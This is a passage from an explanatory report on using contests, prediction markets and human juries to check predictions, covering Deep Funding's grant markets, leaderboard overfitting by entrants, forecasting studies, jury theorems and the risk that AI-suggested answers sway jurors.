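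The gain depends on the size of the change. If the copies' answers were 7.9 and 8.1, Maya's share would be only 50.9%. The gain also depends on the number of verdicts, since a random change helps on some comparisons and hurts on others. If the jury makes 100 comparisons and Maya randomly changes each answer by about a fifth of her typical error, about one copy in six will score better than her original. Those copies will typically reduce the squared error by only 2%. But she can still enter dozens of copies if the organisers can't stop her from opening fake accounts.

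People may also enter variants for honest reasons. Ash, who posted in the same 2026 thread as Limonada, *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, submitted three final lists. The lists used the same approach for the 59 projects that jurors had compared and differed mainly in how much of the total weight they gave the other 39, which was 18.85%, 21.01% or 24.5%. Ash trusted the middle list most and kept the other two in case the middle list's guesses were too high or too low.

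Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta's *Deep Funding* lists this problem first among its reasons for moving from a contest to a market. If Maya had to bet on both 7 and 9, one bet would largely cancel the other.

### Fitting the answers without judging well

An entrant with enough attempts can score well without any judgement. Suppose someone submits 1,000 files of coin flips and the forum scores them on 100 verdicts. The best file will probably agree with about 66 of the verdicts, but on the next 100 it will agree with about 50.

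A public leaderboard makes this easier, because entrants can revise their file after each score. On the forum, an entrant could start with 0.5 for every post and then change a single post to 1. If the leaderboard covers 500 verdicts, the average penalty falls by 0.0005 if the jury found a breach, rises by 0.0015 if it didn't, and stays the same if the jury hasn't read that post. In one part of the 2026 contest, Omniacs.DAO worked out the scoring formula by submitting patterns such as all zeros and all ones. It then took the lead with a file that gave every project the same value, 0.76, and kept improving on it until the organisers released the jury's weights.

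duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, openly optimised for the score in the 2025 contest. The entry used no information about the projects, not even their popularity on GitHub. It took the 374 published comparisons among 45 projects and calculated the list with the smallest average penalty, which was 4.22. That corresponds to missing the jurors' ratios by a factor of nearly 8. No list could have done better on those comparisons, because the jurors' ratios contradict one another.

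The entry used no outside data, on the grounds that it would add noise and increase the risk of overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the known answers. But 45 adjustable weights can still fit many chance patterns. If the jurors' errors are independent and similar in size, the standard formula for this kind of fit predicts an average penalty of about 5.3 on new verdicts about the same pairs. With 171 comparisons covering 59 projects, as in the 2026 data, the penalty on new verdicts would be about twice the penalty on the verdicts used for fitting.

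A more basic problem is that this method has no data on a project that jurors haven't compared with any other. Gasquez found that just fitting the published comparisons would have earned a top-three place in 2025, but added that the approach doesn't generalise. On the forum, it would reproduce the jury's 500 rulings but not help with the other 9,500 posts. Limonada had to fill such gaps in 2026 by guessing from each project's characteristics and its place in the Ethereum ecosystem.

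The usual defence is to keep some verdicts secret until entries close. The organisers of the 2025 trial used 407 comparisons for training and the public leaderboard, and held back others for the final ranking. This caught at least one overfitted entry, a neural network that fell from the provisional top ten to no points, according to the same thread as duemelin's list. But *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* reports that Omniacs.DAO deliberately fitted its 2025 entry to the public leaderboard and still finished sixth on the final one.

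One likely reason is that the public and secret comparisons largely covered the same 45 projects. A list that reflects the jurors' opinion of a project in the public comparisons will also do fairly well on secret comparisons of that project. To test whether an entrant can judge new projects, the organisers have to hold back all the verdicts on some projects. The forum can easily do the same with posts, because each verdict concerns a single post.

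Ranking the models also requires enough secret verdicts to tell good entries apart. Suppose two moderation models disagree on 10% of posts, and the better one agrees with the jury on 60% of those. With 500 secret verdicts, the worse model comes out ahead about 8% of the time. With 50, it comes out ahead about a third of the time, because the models disagree on only about five posts.

Entrants should be able to check how the organisers chose the secret verdicts. One team joined the 2025 contest five hours before the deadline, after the organisers had published the verdicts used for the provisional leaderboard, so it was able to take first place there with a simple fit. The team complained that under the rules the organisers were supposed to divide each juror's comparisons in fixed proportions, but one juror had eight in the training data and two in the test data. It didn't allege manipulation,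 but it couldn't find any documentation of how the organisers had split the data. The organisers could have avoided the complaint by publishing the procedure in advance and using a public random draw.

### How a contest differs from a market

The sponsor of a contest knows in advance how much the prize will cost, and someone with a good model and no savings can win it. In a market, the sponsor has to put up money so that people can trade (about $44,000 in the 2025 trial, most of which came back), and traders have to risk their own money too. Yeung and colleagues count this second requirement as an advantage because a model gets more influence if its owner stakes more on it, but it also gives more influence to a rich owner with a mediocre model.

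Contest entries stop changing at the deadline. If a new kind of scam appears the next day, the forum still has the old answers, while a market price can move within minutes. However, Gasquez warns in *Deep Funding* that a market may reward early entry more than a good model, and so discourage good model builders. In a contest, an entry on the last day counts as much as one on the first. The organisers of the 2026 round have suggested collecting programs instead of files so they can rerun the same entries in later rounds. On the forum, this would also make overfitting harder, because a program would have to judge posts that did not exist when its author wrote it.

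A list of weights is a poor way to express confidence. An entrant who is certain that two projects are equal gives them equal weights, but so does one who thinks the juror is equally likely to rate the first at four times the second or a quarter of it. The only way to look more confident is to spread the weights further apart. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, collinsaondongu scored 98 projects by hand and then tried increasingly uneven versions of the list. Each one did better than the last, up to a version that gave about 37% of the total to the programming language Solidity. The forum's files avoid part of this problem because a probability of 0.97 is more confident than one of 0.6. But the entrant must still fill in all 10,000 posts, including those in a language the model can't read. A trader can skip those posts and bet heavily on the ones the model understands.

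Someone who enters a bad list in a contest loses only the time it took to make, so it is tempting to submit many guesses in the hope that one wins. The sponsor pays the whole prize even if every entry is poor. In a market, traders who make prices worse lose money, at least if they are trading with their own. Seer, the platform that hosts Deep Funding's market, has offered trading credits to model builders who perform well. They keep any profit, and if they lose, they return only what is left. For these traders, the market works much like a contest, because someone else bears their losses.

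## What happened when these designs were tried?

Deep Funding's trial in late 2025 came closest to comparing the contest with the market, because the organisers ran both on the same verdicts about 45 open-source projects. The contest attracted 30 entries, and traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions of each project's weight. According to the organisers' status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers also gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit and three lost a little, but the organisers don't say how the other two did.

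The published counts of the jurors' comparisons differ. The status report gives 700, while Niemerg (2026), in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, gives about 650, from 45 jurors over roughly nine months. A reader who could find only 407 asked about the rest, and an organiser pointed to a public file with 628. The 407 left out the comparisons held back for the final ranking. The team was also keeping some comparisons out of the public file. Those and the 628 probably make up the 700, and 650 seems to be a rough count of the public file.

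The organisers put about $44,000 into the market to give people something to trade against, and got about $38,000 back. They call the $6,000 loss the cost of the information, assuming that prices ended closer to the jury's weights than they began. They did not publish the prices and weights side by side, but the loss is some evidence that they were right. Under Hanson's formula, an operator loses money only if trading raises the price of the correct answer. The trial used a different automated market maker, but a similar rule applies if the operator leaves its money in place and the whole loss comes from trading. In that case, traders can profit as a group only if they leave prices closer to the final answer, as measured by the market maker's own formula.

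This also makes the five profits less impressive. If the organisers lost $6,000 to traders, the traders as a group gained $6,000, so it isn't surprising that more of them made money than lost it.

The loss doesn't show whether the starting estimates were good, and poor ones are easy to improve. Traders also had a lot of help, because many of the jury's verdicts existed before anyone bet on them. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) dates much of the jury's work to the previous winter and spring, and contest entrants could see 407 of the comparisons before their deadline. If the organisers settled the market on the 628 comparisons in the public file, a trader who followed the contest could have seen roughly two-thirds of them in advance.

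The trial also did not test the design's main attraction, which is that prices can be used where no juror gives a verdict. Jurors had compared all 45 projects, so nothing corresponded to the forum's 9,500 unread posts. Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, puts the jurors' reliability first among the open problems. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects mattered more, which limits how well any price could match their verdicts.

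### The $350,000 round

In the next round, the organisers planned to pay grants according to the market's prices. Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for open-source software, and the Ethereum Foundation set aside $350,000 for 98 projects and the software they depend on. The winning model from the trial picked 80 of 201 new candidates, and the operators removed 27 that were inactive or were apps rather than infrastructure. The operators then added 44 projects from the trial and Deep Funding's own code. They used the same model to set the opening prices.

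Three linked markets determine the grants:

1. The first divides the $350,000 among the 98 projects, with prices that add up to 1.
2. The second sets each project's "originality", the share of its grant that it keeps instead of passing on to the software it depends on.
3. The third divides the money that each project passes on among those dependencies.

At the time of the status report, go-ethereum, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, had a price of 3.1% in the first market, which would bring it $10,850. If traders in the second market put its originality at 0.8, it keeps $8,680 and passes on $2,170, so a library with a tenth of the weight among its dependencies gets $217. But if jurors would have put it at 0.9, the library should have received only $108.50. The error of ten percentage points in the second market would double the library's grant, even if traders in the third market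 priced the library correctly.

Every project gets a verdict in the first market, but the jury evaluates only some projects for the other two, so Yeung and colleagues designed a form of refund. In the originality market, a trader exchanges a dollar for 98 tickets, one for each project. If the jury evaluates 14 projects, the ticket for each of those pays a fourteenth of a dollar and the other 84 pay nothing. A trader with an opinion about one project swaps only that project's ticket for a bet that its originality is higher or lower than the price. If the jury skips the project, the trader's other tickets still pay the full dollar. If the jury evaluates it, the trader has risked about seven cents.

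The drawback is that a specialist who wants to risk $10 on one project has to put in $140, and most of that money goes unused. A program with an opinion on all 98 projects can use the same $140 to bet on every one, so the design suits AI traders better than a volunteer who knows one project well.

Few traders of either kind had joined by the time of the status report. The operators had collected about 490 human judgements (200 comparisons between projects, 50 on originality and 240 on dependencies), but trades totalled only $1,500, less than half a cent for each dollar of grants. How far $1,500 can move prices depends on how much money the operators put into the markets. Unless trading has picked up a lot since, the grants will mostly follow the starting estimates, which came from the trial's winning model and, for dependencies, from a language model.

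The verdicts also rest on fewer comparisons per project than in the trial. Each project appears in about 28 comparisons on average in the trial's public file, but in only about four in the new round, which had 200 comparisons among 98 projects. A price that matches a weight based on four comparisons may be matching the opinions of two or three jurors.

Jurors in the new round saw an AI system's suggested answer beside each comparison, so their answers are not independent of the models' predictions. Niemerg built the system from a list of weights by Gasquez, who was also a contestant, and instructed the language model to depart from that list less than 10% of the time. Jurors were free to disagree, but if a contestant or trader used a similar list and came close to the jury, some of the agreement might come from the suggestions.

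The market does not appear to have paid out yet. The operators planned to publish the judgements and settle the market after Gitcoin's next round, GG25. In the related contest, they released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects on 3 June 2026. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* shows that an entrant called Achankun then copied those weights, gave the other 48 projects almost nothing, and took first place with an error of about 0.00000000005. Achankun's lowest error after months of tuning had been 0.2555. The contest closed on 19 June with a final ranking still to come.

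So it is not yet known how close the market's prices came to the verdicts or whether they beat the starting estimates. When the operators settle the market, the 48 projects whose weights they had not released will be the better test, because if trading was still open in June, anyone could have moved the other 50 prices to match the published weights.

In Achankun's log, a list based on the trial's data had a total absolute error of 0.43, which roughly indicates how much room there was for improvement. Half of that error is the share of the money that would go to the wrong projects, about 21%. This probably overstates the problem, because the leaderboard seems to have counted any weight on projects without a published verdict as an error. The list was also a contestant's, so it may differ from the market's opening prices.

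### Predicting one person

A single judge with a public record should be easier to predict than a changing panel. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 test with Elizabeth Van Nostrand as the judge. She is an independent researcher known for judging books by checking a few of their claims. She chose ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Western Europe and spent three minutes on each to record a first guess. Nineteen forecasters, mostly recruited through the effective altruism community and forecasting sites, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. The forecasters did not trade. The organisers paid them a base sum plus a bonus for improving on the group's combined forecast.

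Van Nostrand then researched eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. The forecasters' average had a logarithmic score of about −0.5, compared with about −4 for her own first guesses. According to the study, a score of −0.5 is like giving a 70% chance to something that then happens, and −4 is like giving it about 5%. Roughly, the forecasters put more than ten times as much probability on her eventual answers as she had at first.

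The organisers later repeated the exercise with paid online crowdworkers, who scored about −4. The crowdworkers had less time, and nobody told them who the judge was, so they couldn't look up how Van Nostrand thinks.

The organisers estimated that a combined forecast from all 19 people cost 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand directly, not counting the organisers' own time. They put the ratio of benefit to cost at about 73%, which implies that the forecasters supplied about 88% as much information as her research did. It would be cheaper for a forum with the same ratio to hire more jurors, so forecasters would help only if there weren't enough jurors to hire.

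A smaller group might have been more cost-effective, because most of the value came from the first two predictions on each claim. If costs were spread evenly, two forecasters would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand and supply more than 44% of the information, a ratio of information to cost above 3. But the first person to forecast on most questions was also one of the best, which the organisers could not have known in advance. They also suggested that later predictions may have added less because averaging two or three forecasts had already removed most of the overconfidence, or because later forecasters stuck too closely to the forecasts they could see.

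Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources and arguments before she ruled, although the organisers had removed the forecasters' predictions and opinions. This probably saved her some time, but it let the forecasters influence the answer that determined their pay. She did not change any of her answers after she saw the predictions.

The organisers call the project an exploration rather than an experiment. They changed parts of it along the way and doubled the payments after seeing the results, because the scoring had been too harsh. Two earlier runs, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, had predicted Van Nostrand poorly. Eight claims from one book can show that this sort of forecasting is possible, but they are too few to establish how often it works.

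Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes a similar idea tried with real trading. Kleros builds blockchain-based arbitration, and the judge was its co-founder Clément Lesaege, who also helped design Deep Funding's market. Traders predicted the percentile rating he would give each of 16 films, where 65 means he likes the film more than 65% of those he has rated. He had published his past ratings for them to study.

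Lesaege was to watch only five of the films: the three with the highest prices, one chosen at random and one of his own choice. Bets on the other 11 would make neither a profit nor a loss. Choosing films by price gives traders an incentive to misprice them, much as choosing posts by price did on the forum. If a trader thinks the film in third place is overpriced and bets enough to fully correct its price, the film will probably drop out of the top three and the bet will probably earn nothing.

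Kleros announced the experiment while the market was still open, so the announcement has no results. Five ratings would not prove much anyway. If the films were a random selection from everything Lesaege has rated, guessing 50 each time would miss by an average of 25 points. To be worth paying for, a market's prices would need to be more accurate than that and more accurate than the predictions of a single careful reader of his old ratings.

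### Predicting donations and experiments

Organisers can test forecasters without a jury if another source will supply the answer. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* (Mehta, 2026) describes a contest from early 2025 to predict how Gitcoin's 23rd grant round would divide $1.5 million. Entrants had 36 hours between the end of applications and the start of donations. Eleven submitted valid predictions and competed for $10,000 in prizes.

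The best entry, by Gasquez, had an error of 0.016, and the worst had 0.034. The organisers compared these with about 0.04 for random guessing, an estimate from the technology chief of the company that hosted the contest. Random guessing was easy to beat because many of the projects had raised money before, and the winning models relied on figures such as the number of past contributors and how much each had given. A list that repeats each project's share from the previous round would be a more useful comparison, but the retrospective doesn't include one.

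The contest had no market or jury. It scored models on how well they predicted the money each project received, so a model could do well by predicting which projects were popular, even if the money went to the wrong ones. Mehta's retrospective suggests investigating any project that raises far more than the models predicted, in case it used fake accounts. A person would still have to check, because it could also be a good new project.

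The retrospective recommends that grant organisers produce three lists, one each from the usual process, a contest and a market, and choose the one that best fits their preferences, but says nobody has worked out how to stop them from choosing the list that favours their friends. One commenter objected that they had seen no demand for simulated grant rounds and thought the real test was whether anyone would pay for one.

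Markets on whether scientific findings replicate have a more definite outcome to predict. Researchers trade contracts on a set of published studies, and other teams then repeat the experiments, usually with more participants. A contract pays out if the new experiment finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. In the project on 21 social-science studies mentioned earlier, 13 (62%) replicated, and the final prices averaged about 63%.

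In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled the data from four such projects, covering 103 findings. Counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that a finding would hold up, the markets were right for 73% of them. The organisers had also surveyed researchers about the findings. The average survey answers had a correlation of 0.56 with the results, compared with 0.58 for the prices, so trading added little to what a survey could find out.

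Traders in these markets can also profit from spotting a flaw that everyone else has missed, because the new experiment will probably expose it. If a jury decided the outcome instead, they would profit only if the jurors noticed the flaw too.

### What role did AI play?

| Trial | What settled the forecasts | How much was checked | What AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nostrand study | One researcher's conclusions | 8 of 10 claims | No reported role |
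| GG23 challenge | Actual grants | Every project | Predicted the grants |
| Deep Funding trial | Jurors' comparisons | All 45 projects | Predicted the jury in a contest and a market |
| $350,000 round | Jurors' judgements | 50 of 98 projects had published weights by June 2026 | Screened projects, set opening prices, advised jurors and predicted their verdicts |
| Kleros films | One man's ratings | 5 of 16 films planned | No set role |
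| Replication markets | New experiments | All or nearly all findings | No reported role |

Traders in these markets never predicted a verdict on an AI system's output. In GG23 and Deep Funding, AI systems predicted human choices, and people judged software projects. Jurors compared two projects at a time, and a formula used their verdicts to rank the models' lists. The jurors therefore checked the AI's work in a loose sense, but they never read a list and judged its quality. This is quite different from asking a jury whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe, or whether an AI moderator was right to hide a post.

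No completed trial checked as small a share of its items as supporters have in mind. Even the film experiment planned to check 31%, compared with the 5% suggested on the forum and the 0.01% in Vitalik Buterin's 2024 essay. The dependency market in the $350,000 round should come closer to those rates. At the time of the status report, the market's operators had 240 judgements, while Niemerg's list contained 5,314 links between projects and their dependencies.

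That list also led to the one case in which people directly corrected an AI system's judgements. Niemerg had a language model search each project's code to see how the project used its dependencies, then compare the dependencies in pairs to give each a weight. The projects' maintainers received the table of weights and changed the ones they disagreed with. Several said the system had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. Maintainers typically corrected perhaps four to seven entries, whereas the earlier approach might have had them scan 70 dependencies and compare them from scratch. One maintainer argued for more weight on dependencies that would matter for an upcoming change to Ethereum, a change that the system had no information about.

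This was a human review with AI help and no betting. It seems to have saved the maintainers a lot of effort, but almost all the data came from sessions that the programme's lead joined in person or by call. No second group of maintainers was given an empty table to fill in, so it is hard to tell whether the first group left most of the system's numbers alone because the numbers were right or because they were already there.

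## How should a human jury be chosen, sized and informed?

A jury's mistakes carry over into the market's prices. Adding jurors can reduce these mistakes, and in 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when it does. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that his theorem applies to a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that jurors are competent, meaning that each is right more than half the time, and that they are independent, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger jury is more likely to be right, and a large enough one is almost certain to be.

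If three jurors are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A jury of seven reaches 71%, and a jury of 101 reaches about 98%.

The table shows how often the majority is right under three assumptions about the jurors.

| Jurors | Each right 60% of the time on every post | Each right 40% of the time on every post | Each right 85% of the time on half the posts and 35% on the rest |
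|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 61.1% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 60.4% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 57.3% |

If a type of post misleads most people, adding jurors makes the verdict less accurate. When eleven jurors are each right 40% of the time, their majority verdict is right less often than a coin toss or a single juror.

The last column is closer to what a forum would face. Half the posts are plain and half are sarcastic, and jurors tend to misread the sarcastic ones. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall. A jury of eleven gets almost every plain post right but only 15% of the sarcastic ones, so overall it does slightly worse than a single juror.

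Dietrich (2008), in *The premises of Condorcet’s jury theorem are not simultaneously justified*, argues that no single notion of probability supports both of the theorem's assumptions. For a single post on the forum, the jurors' mistakes may well be independent, but nobody knows whether the jurors are likely to be right, because the post may be one that misleads people. Across all posts, it is reasonable to believe that jurors are right more often than not, but their mistakes are not independent because they cluster on the same posts.

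### What shared error costs

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If the correlation between any two jurors' errors is *r*, the average of *n* votes is as noisy as the average of this many independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.3, eleven jurors carry roughly as much information as 11/4 = 2.75 independent ones. Seven jurors are worth 2.5, thirty are worth 3.1, and no jury is worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. The formula can still overestimate a jury. In the example with sarcastic posts, the correlation is about 0.26, which makes eleven jurors equivalent to about three independent ones by the formula, but they are right 57.3% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent jurors.

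In a Google DeepMind experiment, 475 paid online workers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. This was worse than three independent jurors with the same individual accuracy, who would have been right 84% of the time. Five such jurors would have been right about 90% of the time.

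Practice helped more than numbers did. When Jain and colleagues later went back to the same pool of workers, individual accuracy had risen to 82.7%, which is better than the earlier majority vote. (Some of that rise may come from weaker raters dropping out.)

The forum uses 3,500 votes a week to reach 500 seven-person verdicts. With the same votes, juries of three could cover nearly 1,170 posts. If jurors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a jury of three equals 1.9 independent jurors, compared with 2.5 for a jury of seven. Unless errors are nearly independent, the forum probably gains more from training its jurors and checking more posts than from enlarging each jury.

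### Citizens, experts or volunteers

Expert and lay ratings of the same AI outputs can be almost uncorrelated, as they are in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated by both experts and paid online workers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) finds that the experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the workers' ratings varied mainly with the article being summarised. The workers' ratings are therefore of very little use for choosing the best system.

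*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), which appears to use the same ratings, reports a result that looks like the worse-than-chance case. When workers and experts rated whether a summary was consistent with its source, the agreement between the workers' median rating and the experts was −0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A negative figure can mean that the workers ranked the summaries in the opposite order from the experts or used a different part of the rating scale, and hiring more of the same workers would not fix either problem.

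The gap between lay and expert ratings depends on the question. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median agreement of 0.33 between crowd and expert ratings, with the crowd's ratings too high. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people rated AI emotional support. Two experts agreed closely on how well a reply soothed the user (0.80), but the lay average matched the expert average less well (0.53). On a quality labelled "Endorse", agreement was only 0.40 between the experts and 0.41 between the lay and expert averages. Paying for experts makes little sense on questions where they agree this little.

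These comparisons also treat the experts as correct. That is reasonable for factual consistency, but less obviously so for whether a reply is comforting.

Lay people do better at checking political news than at judging summaries. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers. A likely reason for the difference is that people can look up a factual claim, whereas judging a summary takes careful reading and some idea of what the scale means.

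Most of this evidence comes from paid online workers, who are not a random sample of citizens and often have a reason to hurry. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 of them rated 900 AI responses, and the agreement between each worker's ratings and the average of the others' was only 0.32. A larger panel will average out this disagreement if it comes mostly from carelessness, but not if the workers understood the question differently.

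Volunteers care more, but they choose themselves. The largest example is Community Notes on X, where users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An algorithm publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings and found that 20% of raters supplied roughly 80% of them. In the part of the data with political labels, the most active raters were more polarised than the rest and kept returning to the same authors' posts. When Nudo and colleagues reran the algorithm with different sets of raters, which notes were published often depended on a few dozen very active people.

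*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. However, volunteers often rely on professional fact-checkers for sources, and about 87% of the notes written since the start of 2024 never received enough agreement for a verdict either way. X can leave those posts without a note, but a market can't settle on "needs more ratings", so the forum's jury has to rule on every post it draws.

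The forum can avoid much of the problem with volunteer jurors by assigning posts at random and limiting how many each person judges. This prevents a keen user from repeatedly choosing to judge one opponent's posts.

People also have to accept verdicts they dislike. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a moderation panel's decision and to rate its legitimacy on a seven-point scale. Three domain experts scored 4.17. Three randomly chosen people from a nationally representative pool scored about 3.4, and three users of the platform about 3.2. A computer algorithm scored 3.0 and a coin flip 2.8.

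Lay juries matched expert panels when they had thirty members who had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the case. A nationally representative jury of this kind scored 4.21. Increasing the size from thirty to 3,000 members did not raise the score. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts. All the panels were hypothetical, so people may feel differently after seeing a jury's actual decisions. According to its title, *Trust the crowd* reports that crowdsourced fact-checks reduce confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones do.

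Thirty jurors on each of 500 posts would mean 15,000 votes a week, more than four times the number the forum has. The forum could instead draw each jury of seven from a larger pool of people who have passed a test on the rules, though Martel and colleagues didn't ask whether people would consider such a jury as legitimate.

Discussion made most panels more legitimate in the survey, but evidence on whether it makes them more accurate is mixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2016) describes a basic tension between independence and competence. Discussion can inform jurors, as when one explains that a slur is a quotation from a film, but it can also spread one juror's confident mistake to the rest. If jurors vote privately before and after they talk, the forum can at least see how often discussion changes a verdict and, on posts with a known answer, whether it helps.

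### Finding people who will do it

Recruiting jurors may be the hardest part of forming a human jury. Verdict, the voting tool for Deep Funding's $350,000 round, opened to the public in December 2025, and both Vitalik Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation shared the announcement. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, about 50 people logged in over roughly three months and about 20 completed the process. The operators' status report lists 50 evaluators, which probably includes people who stopped partway.

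The task was long. According to the status report, each evaluator was asked for ten comparisons and three judgements of originality, at two to twenty minutes a question, which adds up to between 26 minutes and more than four hours of work. The only reward was social recognition. Logging in required a name registered on Ethereum, which also put people off.

Most of the data came from personal messages to people the organisers already knew. The best data came from live sessions that the programme's lead held with maintainers, who often needed to talk through what made a dependency important. However, these sessions take an organiser's time as well as a juror's, and an organiser who helps with every verdict could influence them all.

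Niemerg, who built the tool, concluded that motivation was a bigger obstacle than the interface and recommended funding a project only if someone connected with it completes the evaluation. This would bring in up to 98 informed jurors, but they would have a stake in the answers because a high originality score lets a project keep more of its grant. The operators could reduce this conflict of interest by having maintainers judge only other people's projects, although this would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

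Others would pay jurors. Gasquez suggests rewarding maintainers for making comparisons, and Yeung and colleagues mention that confiscated deposits and outside funding could fund paid evaluations. Gasquez also proposes naming jurors publicly so that they have a reputation to protect. But if jurors earn a better reputation by giving answers close to the final result, they have a reason to guess what other jurors will say.

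Recognition alone may not keep people contributing for long. Of the people who wrote their first Community Note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared people whose first note just passed the publication threshold with people whose first note just missed it, and found no clear sign that getting published made people write more.

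With an open call, someone must also decide whose verdicts count. In the $350,000 round, a committee of three reads the submitted comparisons and accepts only those with strong written reasons. This keeps out careless answers, but a large and varied jury can end up reflecting what three people find persuasive. The operators call the committee a stopgap and acknowledge that it has a lot of power. Publishing the rejected verdicts would let others check whether the committee tends to reject verdicts favoring one side.

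### Exaggerated ratios

Jurors in Deep Funding's trial gave ratios with a median of 5. When Niemerg calculated the set of weights that best fitted all their answers, the median ratio between projects was only 1.8. Niemerg concluded that jurors were overstating differences by a factor of about three, partly because they didn't know what a reasonable ratio was.

Some of that gap would appear even if nobody exaggerated. If one juror says A is worth five times as much as B and another says the reverse, the best fit rates them equal. Suppose every juror answers "five times" but two jurors pick different winners 40% of the time, as they did in the trial. Averaging the logarithms of their answers gives a ratio of about 2. The figures of 5 and 1.8 are therefore compatible with jurors who disagree a lot and exaggerate only a little. A cleaner test would compare each juror's answers with one another.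 A juror who says A is worth five times B, and B five times C, should say A is worth 25 times C.

Very large answers can skew how funding is divided. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers reconciled this with the other comparisons, Solidity's share was roughly a quarter of all the funding. The juror may not have intended this, and couldn't see the effect in the original app.

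Gasquez would ask jurors only which project is more valuable. The operators considered this but kept the ratios because they feared that otherwise the money would be spread too evenly and people would gain by splitting one project into several. One version of Gasquez's own entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* relies more on which project jurors chose than on their ratios. Another option is to keep the ratios but show jurors what grants their answers imply and let them revise. The forum can mostly avoid the issue by asking yes-or-no questions.

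### Help from AI

Verdict showed an AI-written summary beside each project. Users praised the summaries more than anything else, and one called them "the BEST part of the app". After reading a summary, several jurors were willing to make comparisons they might otherwise have skipped because they didn't know a project. It is unknown whether their answers were any better.

The summaries were not neutral, either. Language models tend to praise every project, so Niemerg gave the model each project's place in Gasquez's ranking and showed it how to write about projects at different levels. An entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* traces a ranking of this kind to Arbitron, Gasquez's tool for having language models compare projects in pairs. In an earlier run, which Gasquez describes in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, nine models made 612 comparisons. If the ranking behind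 Verdict was made the same way, even jurors who ignored the suggested answers were reading descriptions that reflected how language models had ranked the projects.

The weights that Verdict filled in for maintainers raise the same worry. i-anasop, who entered the contest to predict how jurors would divide credit among dependencies, reasoned that most jurors would probably edit only a few numbers, and so treated the pre-filled weights as the best single guide to the jury's answers. Another entrant trained a model to correct those weights, and each dependency's rank by pre-filled weight accounted for 60% of the model's measured feature importance. If jurors leave most of the AI's numbers unchanged, a contest or market partly rewards people for predicting those numbers.

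But maintainers did not accept the table unchanged. Three projects had public verdicts, and the pre-filled weights differed from these by a total of 1.037. If that is the sum over all three, maintainers gave about 17% of the credit to different dependencies than the AI did. One project's final weights include three dependencies at exactly 0.20 and one at 0.10, which look typed in by a person. A tired maintainer is most likely to have left the defaults unchanged for the many small weights.

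Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help mislead people, using 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time. Showing workers the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced no clear overall gain. It raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong, even though the screen warned workers that the AI could be mistaken. Once workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, ratings and confidence left them less accurate than working alone.

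Verdict gave jurors a suggested winner and ratio with an explanation, which is close to the kind of help that misled people in that experiment. Jurors who know the projects well might resist being misled better than the paid workers did, but the result with practised workers is not encouraging.

The simplest remedy is to have jurors answer before they see any suggestion. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced people's reliance on AI advice. The app could record the first answer, show the suggestion, and let the juror revise their answer, giving a reason. The organisers could then settle the market on the first answers, or at least measure how far the suggestions moved people. Asking a maintainer to weight all 70 dependencies in a table without suggestions would be too much, but they could name the five most important before seeing any weights.

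A forum with plenty of jurors could also withhold AI help from a random fifth of them and compare their verdicts with the others'. With 20 jurors, as in Verdict, a fifth would be four people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Using markets to choose a jury

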